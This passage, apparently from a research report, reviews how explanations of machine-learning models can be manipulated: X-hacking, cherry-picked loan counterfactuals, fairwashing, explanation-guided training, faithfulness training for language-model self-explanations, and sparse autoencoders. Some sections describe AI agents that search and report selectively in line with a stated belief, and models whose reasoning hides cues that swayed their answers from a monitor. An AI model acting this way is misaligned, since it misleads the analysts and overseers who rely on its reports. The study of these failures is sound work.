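Cases of X-hacking would be hard to find even if they were common, because the discarded models usually do not appear in the publication and the published model can pass every check of its accuracy and faithfulness. Sharma and colleagues add that people can X-hack inadvertently, through inexperience or lack of time.

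The closest evidence concerns ordinary statistical estimates. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, re-examined a project in which 42 research teams had used the same survey data to study whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. They had AI agents produce thousands of alternative analyses, kept the 4,392 that passed a review for major errors, and used these as a reference distribution. They then calculated an "m-value" for each result t₀ that the human teams had reported:

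m = 2 × min{Pr(T ≤ t₀), Pr(T ≥ t₀)}

Here T is the result of an analysis drawn at random from the reference distribution. If 2% of those analyses give a result at least as high as the reported one, m is 0.04. This makes m a numerical version of an explanation histogram, using a regression result instead of a SHAP value.

If the teams had reported typical analyses, 5% of their results would have had an m-value below 0.05. In fact, 13.5% did, as did 40% of the statistically significant results. Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting. It is not proof, because only about 80% of the human analyses used methods that the agents had also tried, and some of the others may look extreme because the agents never explored that part of the range.

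Miao and colleagues also tested whether AI agents would search selectively without being told to. They gave each agent a short statement of belief, such as a view for or against immigration, and told it to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent tried 100 models over ten rounds and chose one to report. Agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results in the first round, but their results then diverged, and the gap widened further when they chose which model to report. On the immigration question, this gap reached 72% of the gap between human researchers with opposing views.

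Across four research questions, 137 of the 160 reports passed an AI review for major errors. Human experts examined 40 of them, and a majority of the reviewers passed 31. One agent's whole search took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68.

None of those reports used SHAP, so the experiment does not show how often agents would X-hack. But it weakens one reason for thinking X-hacking must be rare, namely that somebody has to set up a search for the wanted explanation. An analyst who tells an agent what the model ought to show, and then asks for the best model, may get a selective search without asking for one. To find out how often this happens, researchers could audit published SHAP claims the way the finance study audited its 324 papers, if the original authors share their data.

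## Loan refusals: choosing which counterfactual explanation to disclose

A lender can also choose an explanation after settling on a model. Lenders commonly explain a refusal with a counterfactual explanation, which states how an input would have to differ for the model to decide differently, such as "if you had earned €3,000 more, we would have approved the loan". One applicant usually has many such explanations, and all of them can be true. In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues examined whether an outsider can tell when a lender has picked one that hides something.

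### A definition of cherry-picking

The definition starts from everything the lender could have reported. Let F be the set of models the lender considered and M the set of methods for generating counterfactuals. For an applicant x, the candidates are

E(x) = {m(f, x) : f ∈ F, m ∈ M}

where m(f, x) is the explanation that method m produces for model f. (If a method uses random numbers, each seed counts as a separate method.) A utility function scores the candidates, for example by how few features they change, and a fixed rule breaks ties. Reporting any candidate except the top one is cherry-picking.

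The candidate explanations depend on the model as well as the method, so choosing the model is one way of choosing the explanation. Suppose a lender trains ten equally accurate models and deploys the one whose top-ranked explanation doesn't change gender. If the lender declares only that model, F has one member and the disclosed explanation ranks first. An auditor would have to know about the other nine models to object. Wanting a model that ignores gender would be a good reason for the choice, but one counterfactual can't show that the model ignores it, because it describes only one of the many changes that would reverse the decision.

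The definition of cherry-picking does not depend on the lender's motive, so a lender that reports the second-best candidate explanation by mistake has still cherry-picked. Reporting the best candidate under a badly chosen utility function does not count as cherry-picking.

### Five answers for one applicant

In the main example, a model refuses a loan to a 30-year-old woman who has a temporary job and an income of €25,000. Five altered versions of her application would have succeeded. The letters are labels added for this report. A smaller distance means a closer match to her real application.

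| Answer | Income | Gender | Job | Age | Features changed | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €28,000 | Male | Temporary | 30 | 2 | 1.044 |
| B | €30,000 | Female | Permanent | 35 | 3 | 1.500 |
| C | €26,000 | Female | Permanent | 31 | 3 | 1.025 |
| D | €35,000 | Male | Temporary | 32 | 3 | 1.470 |
| E | €30,000 | Male | Permanent | 35 | 4 | 1.803 |

If the lender has said that it prefers the fewest changes, it should report A: she would have got the loan as a man earning €28,000. A lender that doesn't want to mention gender can report B or C instead, which is cherry-picking. (At one point Hinns and colleagues have the lender choose D for this purpose, but D changes gender too, so this must be a slip.)

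The lender can also look at the five answers first and then announce that it ranks them by distance. To calculate the distance, it rescales income and age so that the lowest value among the six applications, real and altered, is 0 and the highest is 1. It counts a change of gender or job as 1. The distance is √(0.3² + 1²) = 1.044 for A and √(0.1² + 1² + 0.2²) = 1.025 for C. C now ranks first, and it does not change gender. Hinns and colleagues call this "omittance" because the lender omits the utility it really used and states a respectable one that gives the answer it wanted. Distance is a standard measure, and the lender could honestly argue for it here because counting changes leaves three answers tied.

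The lender also chooses the scale, and it could just as reasonably take the lowest and highest values from all its customers. If their incomes spanned €200,000 and their ages 50 years, the distances would be 1.00011 for A and 1.00021 for C, and the answer that mentions gender would rank first again. Fixing the utility in advance therefore means fixing the scale too.

A lender could defend C as better advice because the applicant can look for a permanent job but can't act on an explanation about gender. That is a fair point if she wants to know how to get a loan, but she needs A to know whether the lender treated her fairly. The lender can disclose both. In another example from the same paper, a woman follows the advice she got, earns more, and gets her loan two years later, without ever learning that the model would have accepted her at once if she had been a man.

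### Tests on census records

Hinns and colleagues ran versions of this on the Adult dataset, a collection of US census records used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They used a random forest and the random search mode of a program called DiCE. DiCE replaces one feature with the value from another person's record, then tries two features, then three, until a combination changes the prediction. They ran it with ten random seeds to get ten candidate explanations for each person. The simulated provider chose among them to avoid changes to sex, relationship or marital status.

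When the provider claimed to rank by distance, ten cases were enough to expose the false claim, because some of the reported explanations were not the closest of the ten candidates. When it claimed to rank by the number of changes, the first ten cases showed no discrepancy, because the provider could always find an acceptable candidate that tied for the fewest changes. In the first 100 cases, however, eight explanations changed more features than necessary.

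The auditor's main problem here was a small sample. If 8% of cases contain a discrepancy, a random sample of ten will include none of them 43% of the time (0.92¹⁰), but a sample of 36 will include at least one 95% of the time. Since the auditor can rerun everything, one unexplained case is enough. It is harder to catch a provider that waits to see which cases the auditor will check and then looks for a stated utility that fits all of them.

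A second experiment tested whether selection lowers the quality of explanations. The researchers varied the forest's seed 50 times and DiCE's seed 50 times. They ran each version twice, once with every feature open to change and once with only the non-sensitive ones, and averaged the results over 500 people. In 25 of the 100 pairs with matching seeds, the restricted search gave sparser answers on average than the unrestricted one. This can happen because DiCE stops at the first answer it finds, and restricting the features can keep it from making unnecessary changes. Changing DiCE's seed shifted the averages more than changing the forest's seed did, and switching DiCE's search method shifted them even more.

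Hinns and colleagues conclude that the usual quality measures can't distinguish cherry-picked explanations from ordinary ones. That is true for an auditor who has only one set of explanations. But the restricted answers were not sparser in the other 75 pairs, so the restriction does seem to have a detectable effect on average.

An auditor could also check more directly whether the reported explanations ever change sex, relationship or marital status. If 5% of unselected explanations would change one of them, 100 reported explanations would contain no such change only 0.6% of the time by chance. The provider could reply that it leaves out features people can't change, which is a respectable policy, but it would then have admitted the restriction, and the auditor would know what to test.

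### What an auditor can establish

How much an auditor can check depends on what the provider shares. Hinns and colleagues distinguish three levels of access:

| Access | What the auditor has | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Full procedural | The code, models, methods, utility and seeds that the provider declares | Whether the explanations follow from the declared procedure |
| Partial procedural | Some of these, such as code without seeds, or a private model that answers queries | Whether the explanations could have come from the procedure |
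| Explanation-only | Explanations that applicants or journalists have pooled | Very little in practice |

A provider can try 50 seeds, keep the one whose explanations it prefers, and publish the code with that seed. Even people with full access who run the code will get the same explanations, but will not learn about the other 49 runs. An explanation histogram covering other seeds and methods could at least show whether the result is unusual.

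An auditor who can query the model can submit every application twice, once as a man's and once as a woman's, and count how many decisions change. The result doesn't depend on which explanation the provider chooses to disclose. The test misses features that stand in for gender, unless the auditor thinks to vary those as well.

An auditor who sees only the explanations is in a much worse position. Hinns and colleagues prove that cherry-picking is undetectable if nothing restricts the models, methods or utility. If every possible model and method is allowed, then for any explanation, some model and method produce it, so E(x) contains every possible explanation. To clear a provider, the auditor would have to show that none of these ranks above the reported one, and in general no finite procedure can do that. Proving cherry-picking can be much quicker, because the auditor needs to find only one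 explanation that ranks higher.

The proposition is less alarming than it sounds because its assumptions are so loose. Even if the provider had to rank explanations by distance, the unrestricted set would include "if you had earned €1 more", since some imaginable model sets its approval threshold exactly there. Nearly every real explanation would rank below that one, so nearly every honest lender would count as a cherry-picker. The definition becomes useful only when the provider has declared which models and methods are under consideration.

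### Why simple models help

Restricting the type of model makes some false reports detectable. Hinns and colleagues give the example of a rule that approves an applicant if gender has the code 1 or income is above 50,000, but not both. A refused applicant with code 0 would learn that a higher income would have helped, while one with code 1 would learn that a lower income would have helped.

A linear scorecard multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so a higher income must either help every applicant or hurt every applicant. It therefore cannot produce both explanations. If the lender claims to use a linear scorecard, these two applicants can disprove the claim by comparing their letters.

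The general result uses the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which is the size of the largest set of cases that the models in a class can label in every possible way. For linear models with two features it is three, and the rule above needs a particular labelling of four cases that no linear model can produce. If a set of explanations implies behaviour too complex for the declared class, they cannot all have come from one model in that class.

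This detects a false claim about the model, but not selective disclosure from a real scorecard, since all five answers in the loan example could come from one linear scorecard. The greater advantage of a scorecard is that an auditor who has it can read off, without any counterfactuals, how many points the lender gives for being male. Hinns and colleagues note that retail banks have long used linear scorecards, but by custom and not because the law requires it.

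### Fairwashing

A provider can also mislead with an explanation of the whole model. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) studied explanations that make an unfair model look fair. Such an explanation is often a surrogate, a simple model trained to imitate a complex one. Many surrogates imitate the original with similar accuracy, so a provider can publish one that treats groups more equally than the original does. Their algorithm, LaundryML, searches through lists of simple rules for ones that both match the original model and look fair.

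For example, suppose a model approves 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. A surrogate makes the same decisions, except that it refuses five more men and approves five more women. It matches 95% of the model's decisions, yet the gap in approval rates falls from 20 percentage points to 10. With 90% agreement, the gap could disappear. Real rule lists can't change individual decisions this freely, so these figures are the best case for the provider.

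Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, found that fairwashed surrogates also worked for people whose cases the provider had not used to build them, and could transfer to other complex models. They expect fairwashing to be difficult to detect in practice. They propose measuring the risk by the range of unfairness among all surrogates that match the model well, much as Fisher and colleagues reported the range of a feature's importance among all good models. Another proposed check compares how closely the surrogate matches the original model within each group. It would detect no problem in the example above, because the surrogate is wrong about five people in each group of 100.

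A true but cherry-picked counterfactual can make an unfair model look fair. A fairwashed surrogate, by contrast, is unfaithful because it gives the wrong decision for some applicants. In *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023) also count it as fairwashing when a bank that favours one demographic group tells a refused applicant that double the income would have secured the loan.

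### Legal duties in the European Union

Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, people can demand an explanation of an automated credit assessment. The leading case began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the EU Court of Justice's press release on the judgment, the company responsible must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which data it used and how. The explanation must also enable the person to challenge the decision.

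The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result, which is effectively a counterfactual explanation. It did not say which change to report. An applicant could argue that C fails the Court's standard if it conceals the grounds for a challenge, but she would have to know about A to make that argument. A company that claims trade secrecy must still give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides what the applicant may see. In some cases, an outsider could therefore get more than the explanation alone.

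The AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. This right applies only to certain high-risk systems, and only where other EU law does not already provide it (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). High-risk systems include those that evaluate people's creditworthiness (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026). BEUC, a European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively, but Article 86 has no rule for choosing among true explanations.

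It is also unclear whether refused applicants can use Article 86 yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, kept that date but delayed the rules that classify these systems as high-risk, which will now apply from 2 December 2027. Even then, the Act will cover a private lender's existing system only if its design changes significantly after that date.

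The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) creates a newer and more specific right for consumer loans. People whose creditworthiness a lender assesses automatically can ask for human intervention, including a clear explanation of the assessment and its logic. The directive does not tell lenders how to rank explanations either. Each country has to put it into national law. Germany's new rules apply from 20 November 2026, according to Verbraucherzentrale NRW's consumer advice page *Neues Kreditrecht ab 20. November 2026*. Spain was late, and in October the European Commission gave it two months to adapt its rules, as reported in Qué!'s *Bruselas da dos meses a España para adaptar la normativa de créditos* (2026).

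### Legal duties in the United States

American law comes closer to a ban on leaving things out. The official commentary on Regulation B, the rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to disclose the principal reasons for a refusal. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. If gender was one, a letter that mentioned only income and employment would break the rule. (It is also illegal to refuse credit because of someone's sex, so a lender has a strong motive to hide it.)

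However, the lender has some freedom in deciding which reasons are principal. The commentary says no single method is required and describes two acceptable ones. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants.

Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for income and 20 for credit history. Applicants who just passed averaged 30 for income and 38 for credit history, while all applicants averaged 45 and 40. The applicant's biggest shortfall is in credit history when compared with those who just passed (18 points, against 10 for income), but in income when compared with all applicants (25 points, against 20 for credit history). A lender could list both reasons. But the CFPB considers more than four reasons unlikely to help, so when there are many factors, the choice of comparison method can determine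 which ones the applicant sees.

In the letter, the lender need only name a factor, such as "length of residence", without giving a counterfactual or explaining how the factor counted against the applicant. The rule also doesn't govern which model the lender chooses. In the loan simulation by Caraker and colleagues, the main reason for a refusal often depended on which model the lender used, and each reason could have been accurate for its model.

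Lenders must still give reasons for refusing a loan after this year's revision of Regulation B, but applicants may now be able to do less with them. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains that since 21 July 2026 the regulation no longer includes the "effects test", under which a neutral-looking practice could be unlawful because of its effect on a protected group. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, from the consumer law organisation NCLC, argues that this contradicts 50 years of authority on what the Equal Credit Opportunity Act means. If the CFPB's reading stands, when a refusal letter accurately names a feature closely tied to gender, that link alone would no longer suggest a violation.

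Hinns and colleagues want regulators to agree on standards for each field. For banking, these would cover the utility, the features that may change, the types of model and the methods for generating counterfactuals. They also want rules for choosing seeds, and they want limits on computation set in search steps, because a time limit gives different results on different machines. Such standards would leave a lender less room to choose, though it could still train several permitted models and declare only one.

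## Training models until their explanations match human expectations

Unlike a lender that only picks among true explanations, a developer can change the model itself by training it until its explanations look right. In explanation-guided training, people mark the evidence that ought to matter, such as the pixels of an animal or the words that make a review positive. Training then penalises the model both for wrong answers and for attributions that differ from the marked evidence.

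### The loss and what λ trades

Most versions minimise a sum of two terms:

L = L_task(f(x), y) + λ · d(E(f, x), H)

- L_task is the ordinary training loss. It is small when the model f gives a high probability to the correct answer y.
- E(f, x) is the attribution that one chosen method produces for the model's output on case x.
- H holds the human marks, usually 1 for each pixel or word that should matter and 0 for the rest.
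- d measures how far the attribution is from the marks, for example by their average absolute difference.
- λ sets how much that distance counts.

Suppose one wolf classifier relies on snow and has a task loss of 0.30 and a distance of 0.50, while another relies on the animal and has a task loss of 0.34 and a distance of 0.10. Their totals are 0.30 + 0.50λ and 0.34 + 0.10λ, which are equal at λ = 0.1. Training favours the snow classifier when λ is below 0.1 and the animal classifier when λ is above it. If λ is very large, wrong answers hardly affect the total, and the model may learn nothing useful.

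Validation accuracy is a poor guide to λ if the validation photographs also show every wolf in snow.

### The original case for explanation-guided training

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) reasoned in *Right for the Right Reasons* that if explanations faithfully describe a model, making them match expert knowledge should bring the model's behaviour closer to that knowledge. As the explanation E, they used the gradient, which also produces the simplest saliency maps. Speed matters because training needs a new explanation of every case at every step. The gradient took 0.000045 seconds per image, compared with 1.54 seconds for LIME.

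Their marks showed what should not matter. With A_nd = 1 if feature d is irrelevant to case n, and 0 otherwise, the penalty was

λ₁ Σ_n Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log ŷ_nk)²

where ŷ_nk is the probability the model gives to class k. This shrinks the model's sensitivity to the irrelevant features. Ross and colleagues preferred it to demanding large gradients on relevant features, because even a relevant feature can have a small gradient when the model is sure of its answer.

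In one test, researchers added a small grey square to a corner of each image of a handwritten digit. The shade of the square corresponded to the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network classified 99.6% of the training images correctly but only 55% of the test images. The same kind of network reached 96% on digits without squares. When the researchers penalised gradients on the squares, test accuracy returned to that level.

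In another test, the researchers attached measurements of iris flowers to breast-cancer records. An ordinary network's accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when they removed the flower measurements from the test data. A penalised network did almost equally well with and without them. Since the penalty affected accuracy, it must have changed what the networks relied on as well as how their explanations looked. But the researchers had planted the misleading features themselves, so they could mark them exactly.

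When the validation set shares the misleading feature, Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the task loss and the penalty are about the same size. Being off by a factor of ten made little difference to accuracy.

They also proposed a method for when nobody knows which features to mark. It trains one model, penalises the features that model used most, trains a second model under that penalty, and repeats the process. An expert then chooses among the resulting models. On the digits with grey squares, the second model already recovered the normal accuracy. The expert is still selecting a model by its explanations, but at least sees several accurate models that work differently. On the atheism and Christianity posts from the LIME experiments, test accuracy was unstable from one model to the next, so a sensible-looking list of words did not guarantee a good classifier.

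### How the penalty can fall without a change in what the model uses

The penalty depends only on the output of one attribution method, so anything that shrinks the penalized attribution lowers the penalty, even if the model still relies on the feature. For example, suppose the amount of snow in a photograph, s, ranges from 0 to 1, and every training photograph has either none (s = 0) or a full covering (s = 1). A classifier gives a 10% chance of "wolf" whenever s is below 0.4 and a 90% chance whenever it is above 0.6, with a steep rise in between. The curve is flat at s = 0 and s = 1, so the gradient for snow and the penalty are both zero on every training photograph. Yet removing all the snow from a fully covered photograph lowers the chance of "wolf" by 80 percentage points. The gradient correctly measures the effect of tiny changes in snow, but the developer wanted to know the effect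 of large ones.

Penalizing attention weights can fail for a different reason. A transformer, the usual design for language models, processes text in layers, and the attention weights in each layer set how much the model draws on each word's position. In a film review, lower layers may already have moved information from "Spielberg" into the position of "great". If the penalty covers only the top layer's weights, the model can put all its top-layer weight on "great" and still use the director's name.

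### Sentiment classifiers: better-looking attention, same reliance

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, tested whether this happens. They trained classifiers to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, using training data that marked the words justifying each label. They then tested the classifiers' accuracy on four other collections of reviews (Movies, Yelp, IMDB and Amazon).

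The researchers used three attribution methods as E, one at a time: top-layer attention, attention rollout (which combines attention weights across all layers), and gradient × input. They also explained each trained model with methods not used in its training, including DecompX, which traces each word's contribution through the whole network. If a model really relies more on the marked words, these other methods should show it too.

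The table gives plausibility as the percentage chance that a marked word gets a higher attribution than an unmarked one, so 50 means the attributions are unrelated to the marks. F1 is a measure of accuracy that gives equal weight to both classes. All figures are averages over 15 random seeds.

| Training | Plausibility: top-layer attention | Plausibility: attention rollout | Plausibility: DecompX | Mean F1 on the four new collections |
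|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 35.6 | 27.9 | 57.5 | 90.1 |
| Penalty on top-layer attention | 78.6 | 27.9 | 57.8 | 91.0 |
| Strict limit on attention rollout | 63.2 | 89.1 | 81.3 | 88.1 |

The penalty on top-layer attention more than doubled plausibility by that measure but hardly changed it by the other two. The score for one further method rose from 59.0 to 64.5. A layer-by-layer check showed that only the top layer had changed. Ferreira and colleagues call this "hacking" the loss, meaning that the model's use of unmarked words is hidden in the lower layers.

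The model may have done better on new data, but the gain was small compared with the variation between seeds and seemed to come largely from fewer runs going badly wrong. The other methods gave almost no sign that the model relied on different words. A developer who looked only at the attention weights and the F1 scores would still conclude that the model did better because it relied on more sensible words.

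Attention rollout is harder to game because it covers every layer. When the researchers added it to the loss, its plausibility barely rose, from 27.9 to 28.7, because they had chosen the settings that classified best. They then minimised the task loss while keeping the distance d at or below a limit b, set close to the lowest distance that training could reach on its own. This made the model rely on the marked words, according to every method they tried, but average F1 on the new collections fell by two points. Applying the same limit to gradient × input lowered F1 more, from 91.0 to 75.8 on Movies.

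The researchers also looked for a way to predict which runs would do well on new data. Plausibility showed no clear relation to F1 on the new reviews, whether it was measured on the original reviews or the new ones. Accuracy on the original reviews was no better a predictor. The study covers one task and one pre-trained model, so results could differ with other marks or other tasks. It is still strong evidence against using plausibility to choose among runs of this kind.

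### Planted spurious features in images

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested image classifiers on data where they controlled both the right and the wrong evidence. Each image showed one of ten kinds of clothing on a photographic background, and the outline of the clothing served as the human marks. They planted one of three spurious features: a coloured square in the corner, a particular type of background, or a tint over the whole image. The feature matched the kind of clothing in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. In the main test set it was random, so it matched 10% of the time.

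They compared four additions to the training loss, all of which use the same outlines:

| Objective | What it adds to training |
|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Images of the clothing alone, on a plain background, with the correct label |
| Uncertainty | Images with the clothing covered, and a penalty for favouring any class |
| Invariance | A penalty on attribution outside the clothing |
| Alignment | A penalty when the attribution map differs from the outline |

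The first two change the images that the network learns from. Invariance and Alignment act on its explanations, using the gradient as E.

For each objective, the researchers tried five values of λ from 0.05 to 1, with five seeds each, and reported results for the value with the highest accuracy on the test set where the planted feature was random. This makes the accuracy gains somewhat optimistic, because the researchers measured them on the same test set they used to choose λ. An ordinary developer also wouldn't have such a test set for choosing λ.

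Even with this advantage, the two attribution penalties raised accuracy by at most 1.6 percentage points on average, while the Sufficiency images raised it by up to 4.8. Plausibility, measured as the share of attribution that fell on the clothing, rose by up to 14 points on average with the attribution penalties and by less with Sufficiency, although λ was not chosen for plausibility.

Dembinsky and colleagues directly tested what the networks relied on by showing them only the clothing or only the planted feature. Sufficiency shifted reliance towards the clothing most consistently when the planted feature was a square or a strongly correlated background. It worked less well against the tint, because the tint also covers the clothing and isolating the clothing does not remove it.

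To measure faithfulness, they erased pixels in steps of 5%, once from the highest attribution down and once from the lowest up. If a map is faithful, the prediction should change early in the first case and late in the second. The score was

Σ_i (L_i − M_i) · ((n − i + 1)/n)³

where M_i is 1 if the original prediction survives the first i steps from the top and 0 if not, L_i is the same for steps from the bottom, and n is the number of steps. With 20 steps, the first counts fully and the tenth has a weight of only 0.17.

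Faithfulness rose in some settings and fell in others. For example, when the researchers combined all four objectives on images where the coloured square matched the clothing 95% of the time, accuracy improved and the network relied more on the clothing. The maps also showed more of the clothing but became less faithful.

A network can improve while its map becomes less accurate if training changes the map more than the network. Suppose the square accounts for 80% of a network's reliance and 80% of the attribution in its map. After training, it accounts for 60% of the reliance but only 10% of the attribution. The network is better because it relies less on the square, but the map now understates that reliance. Plausibility rises reliably because Invariance and Alignment push the map towards the outline at every step, but no term in the loss rewards a match between the map and the network.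 Plausibility also improved more for the gradient-based methods than for LIME, SHAP or a method that covers parts of the image.

Both penalties convert each attribution map to shares that add up to 1, which may have made this worse. If a network's sensitivity to the clothing grows from 1 to 9, the square's share falls from 50% to 10% even though the network's sensitivity to the square stays at 1. Ross and colleagues avoided this by penalising the raw size of the gradient. They also used simpler images and made the penalty about as large as the task loss, whereas the Invariance penalty was sometimes a hundred times smaller. It is therefore hard to say why their penalty restored accuracy and these mostly did not.

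Dembinsky and colleagues do not reject attribution penalties altogether, citing work on detecting cracks in materials where the target map came from the physical stress around the crack's tip rather than from human expectations. But someone who has already marked the evidence can often make better use of it by cutting out the marked parts and training on those than by adding a penalty.

### Choosing a classifier from a trade-off curve

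The best-known objection to this pessimism comes from text classifiers trained in much the same way as Sufficiency. Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024), in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, minimised

w₁ · L_task + w₂ · L_marks, with w₁ + w₂ = 1

where L_marks trains the classifier on the marked words alone. It raises the score that these words give to the correct class and lowers the score from random words in the same text. No attribution method appears in the loss, so training cannot exploit the weaknesses of one.

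Changing the weights gives a trade-off curve similar to the range of models from a directed X-hacking search, but with plausibility as the second goal. Resck and colleagues trained 30 hate-speech classifiers with different weights, measured the plausibility of their LIME explanations, and picked a good compromise by eye. They then tested the models on a second collection of hateful tweets, which targeted particular groups.

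| Choice | Accuracy on the original test | Plausibility | Performance on the new tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected model | −0.80 | +1.11 | +0.47 |
| Another model on the curve | −3.64 | +0.97 | +1.32 |

All changes are in percentage points, relative to training on the task loss alone. The results are small but encouraging, since performance on the new tweets rose along most of the curve and not just at the selected point. Of these two models, the one with the smaller gain in plausibility had the larger gain on new data, so even here a developer could not infer one gain from the other.

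Gains in plausibility came with widely varying changes in accuracy. A simpler classifier based on word counts gained 6.96 points of plausibility on the original hate-speech data but lost 9.35 points of accuracy, while several classifiers of short messages improved slightly on both measures.

Jacovi and Goldberg have argued that developers should not pursue plausibility, because an explainer built to convince people may justify decisions unfaithfully. Resck and colleagues answer this ethical objection by saying that they only change how the model decides and never adjust the explainer. That is a good defence of their training method, but not of their choice of model. They picked the model by hand from curves drawn on the test data, using the same plausibility scores that they then reported, so some of the 1.11 points may be due to luck.

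### Rewarding faithfulness instead of looks

A plausibility penalty compares an explanation with marks that people made without reference to the model, while a faithfulness reward compares it with the result of an experiment on the model. If a wolf classifier relies on snow, the penalty favours an explanation that points to the animal, and the reward favours one that mentions snow. Because the model changes during training, the correct explanation can change too, so nobody can fix the set of correct explanations in advance.

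Researchers have tried this with language models that explain their own answers in words. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, built the training examples by removing one word at a time from a text x and measuring the influence of each word w:

I(w) = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x without w)

Here ŷ is the model's answer, right or wrong. The researchers then trained the model to name, when asked, the word that most influenced its answer. They counted an explanation as faithful if removing the named word changed the answer.

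For the larger of two models, with 13 billion parameters, the share of faithful explanations on a sentiment task rose from 14.0% to 25.5%. Even the words picked by the formula changed the answer only about 30% of the time, so this result is better than it looks. Training on correct sentiment labels instead left the share at 14.1%. After training on sentiment alone, the model also did better on two other tasks, by 7.2 points for judging whether one sentence follows from another and 4.4 points for sorting news by topic. The improvement carried over to these tasks when the model listed words, but not reliably when it had to rewrite the text.

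The scores could improve because the model has become less sure of its answers, which makes it more likely to change them whichever word is removed. Doi and colleagues report no serious loss of accuracy, but their figures show that the larger model's accuracy on news topics fell from 81.5% to 59.7% after training to name words. On sentiment it rose from 71.2% to 78.8%, so this worry applies mainly to the other tasks. Removing random words as a comparison would show how much of the gain came from better explanations.

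*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) bases the reward on an experiment that tests whether inserting a word changes the model's answer. In the paper's example, a model reads that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report and answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. When the researchers insert the word "secretly", the model answers that Jordan wanted to take credit. An explanation of the new answer earns 1 if it mentions "secretly" and 0 if it does not, however convincing it sounds. If the inserted word does not change the answer, the scores are reversed. Half the training cases were of each kind, so a model that always or never mentioned the insertion would earn only half the reward.

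By contrast, some earlier training methods rewarded explanations that helped an outside judge reach the correct answer. Cheah and colleagues argue that this favours plausibility, because a persuasive explanation can be rewarded even if it hides the bias behind the model's answer.

They measured success as the correlation between whether an insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. For hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", the correlation rose from near zero to 0.664 for one model and 0.607 for another, and reached 0.691 on data from outside the training tasks. The paper gives the same three figures for a different experiment, in which models only had to say whether an insertion had changed their answer, so one set may be a copying error. Training on inserted words carried over to hints for only one model, and only weakly, with a correlation of 0.178.

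The explanations also became shorter, which lowers the risk of mentioning something irrelevant but tells the reader less. Before training began, the researchers recorded which insertions mattered. Those records went out of date as the model changed, so part of the improvement may come from the model's answers shifting to fit the records.

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded a model's written reasoning when a second model could use it to predict the first model's answer to a changed question. In one set of tests, the change was to remove a cue such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X". These tests scored how well a monitor could tell whether the cue had influenced the answer. The score was the geometric mean of the share of real influences detected and the share of non-influences correctly cleared, so a monitor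 that never reported an influence would get 0. Training raised this score by 35 points, but the improvement did not extend to cues that argued against an answer. For more general changes to the question, the second model's accuracy rose by only 2 points.

Hase and Potts deliberately take no position on which evidence a model should use. A model trained their way may keep deferring to the supposed professor, as long as its reasoning discloses this. Someone choosing between two models that defer equally often could easily reject the one that discloses it and keep the one that doesn't, because the second model's reasoning looks more sensible.

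## Sparse autoencoders: choosing interpretability tools by automated scores

Researchers who study a language model usually don't change the model but choose a tool to explain it. A common choice is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which represents the model's internal activity as thousands of features, ideally ones that people can describe in a few words. Different training methods produce different SAEs for the same model. Checking their features by hand would take too long, so researchers often compare SAEs using an automated interpretability score.

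### How an SAE is trained

Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers for every token (a word or part of a word). A single number tends to respond to several unrelated things. One hypothesis, called superposition, is that the model stores more concepts than it has numbers by giving each concept its own direction, which is a particular combination of the numbers. Concepts can share numbers because only a few concepts are present at once.

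An SAE tries to recover these directions. Its encoder turns the model's numbers x into feature activities z, and its decoder tries to rebuild x from z:

- z = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)
- x̂ = W_d z + b_d

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and each column of W_d is the direction of one feature. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the sum of the feature activities, so most of them end up at zero. Some SAEs instead keep only a fixed number of the largest activities. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. These SAEs turned 2,304 numbers from the model into 73,728 features, with between 80 and 320 active at a time.

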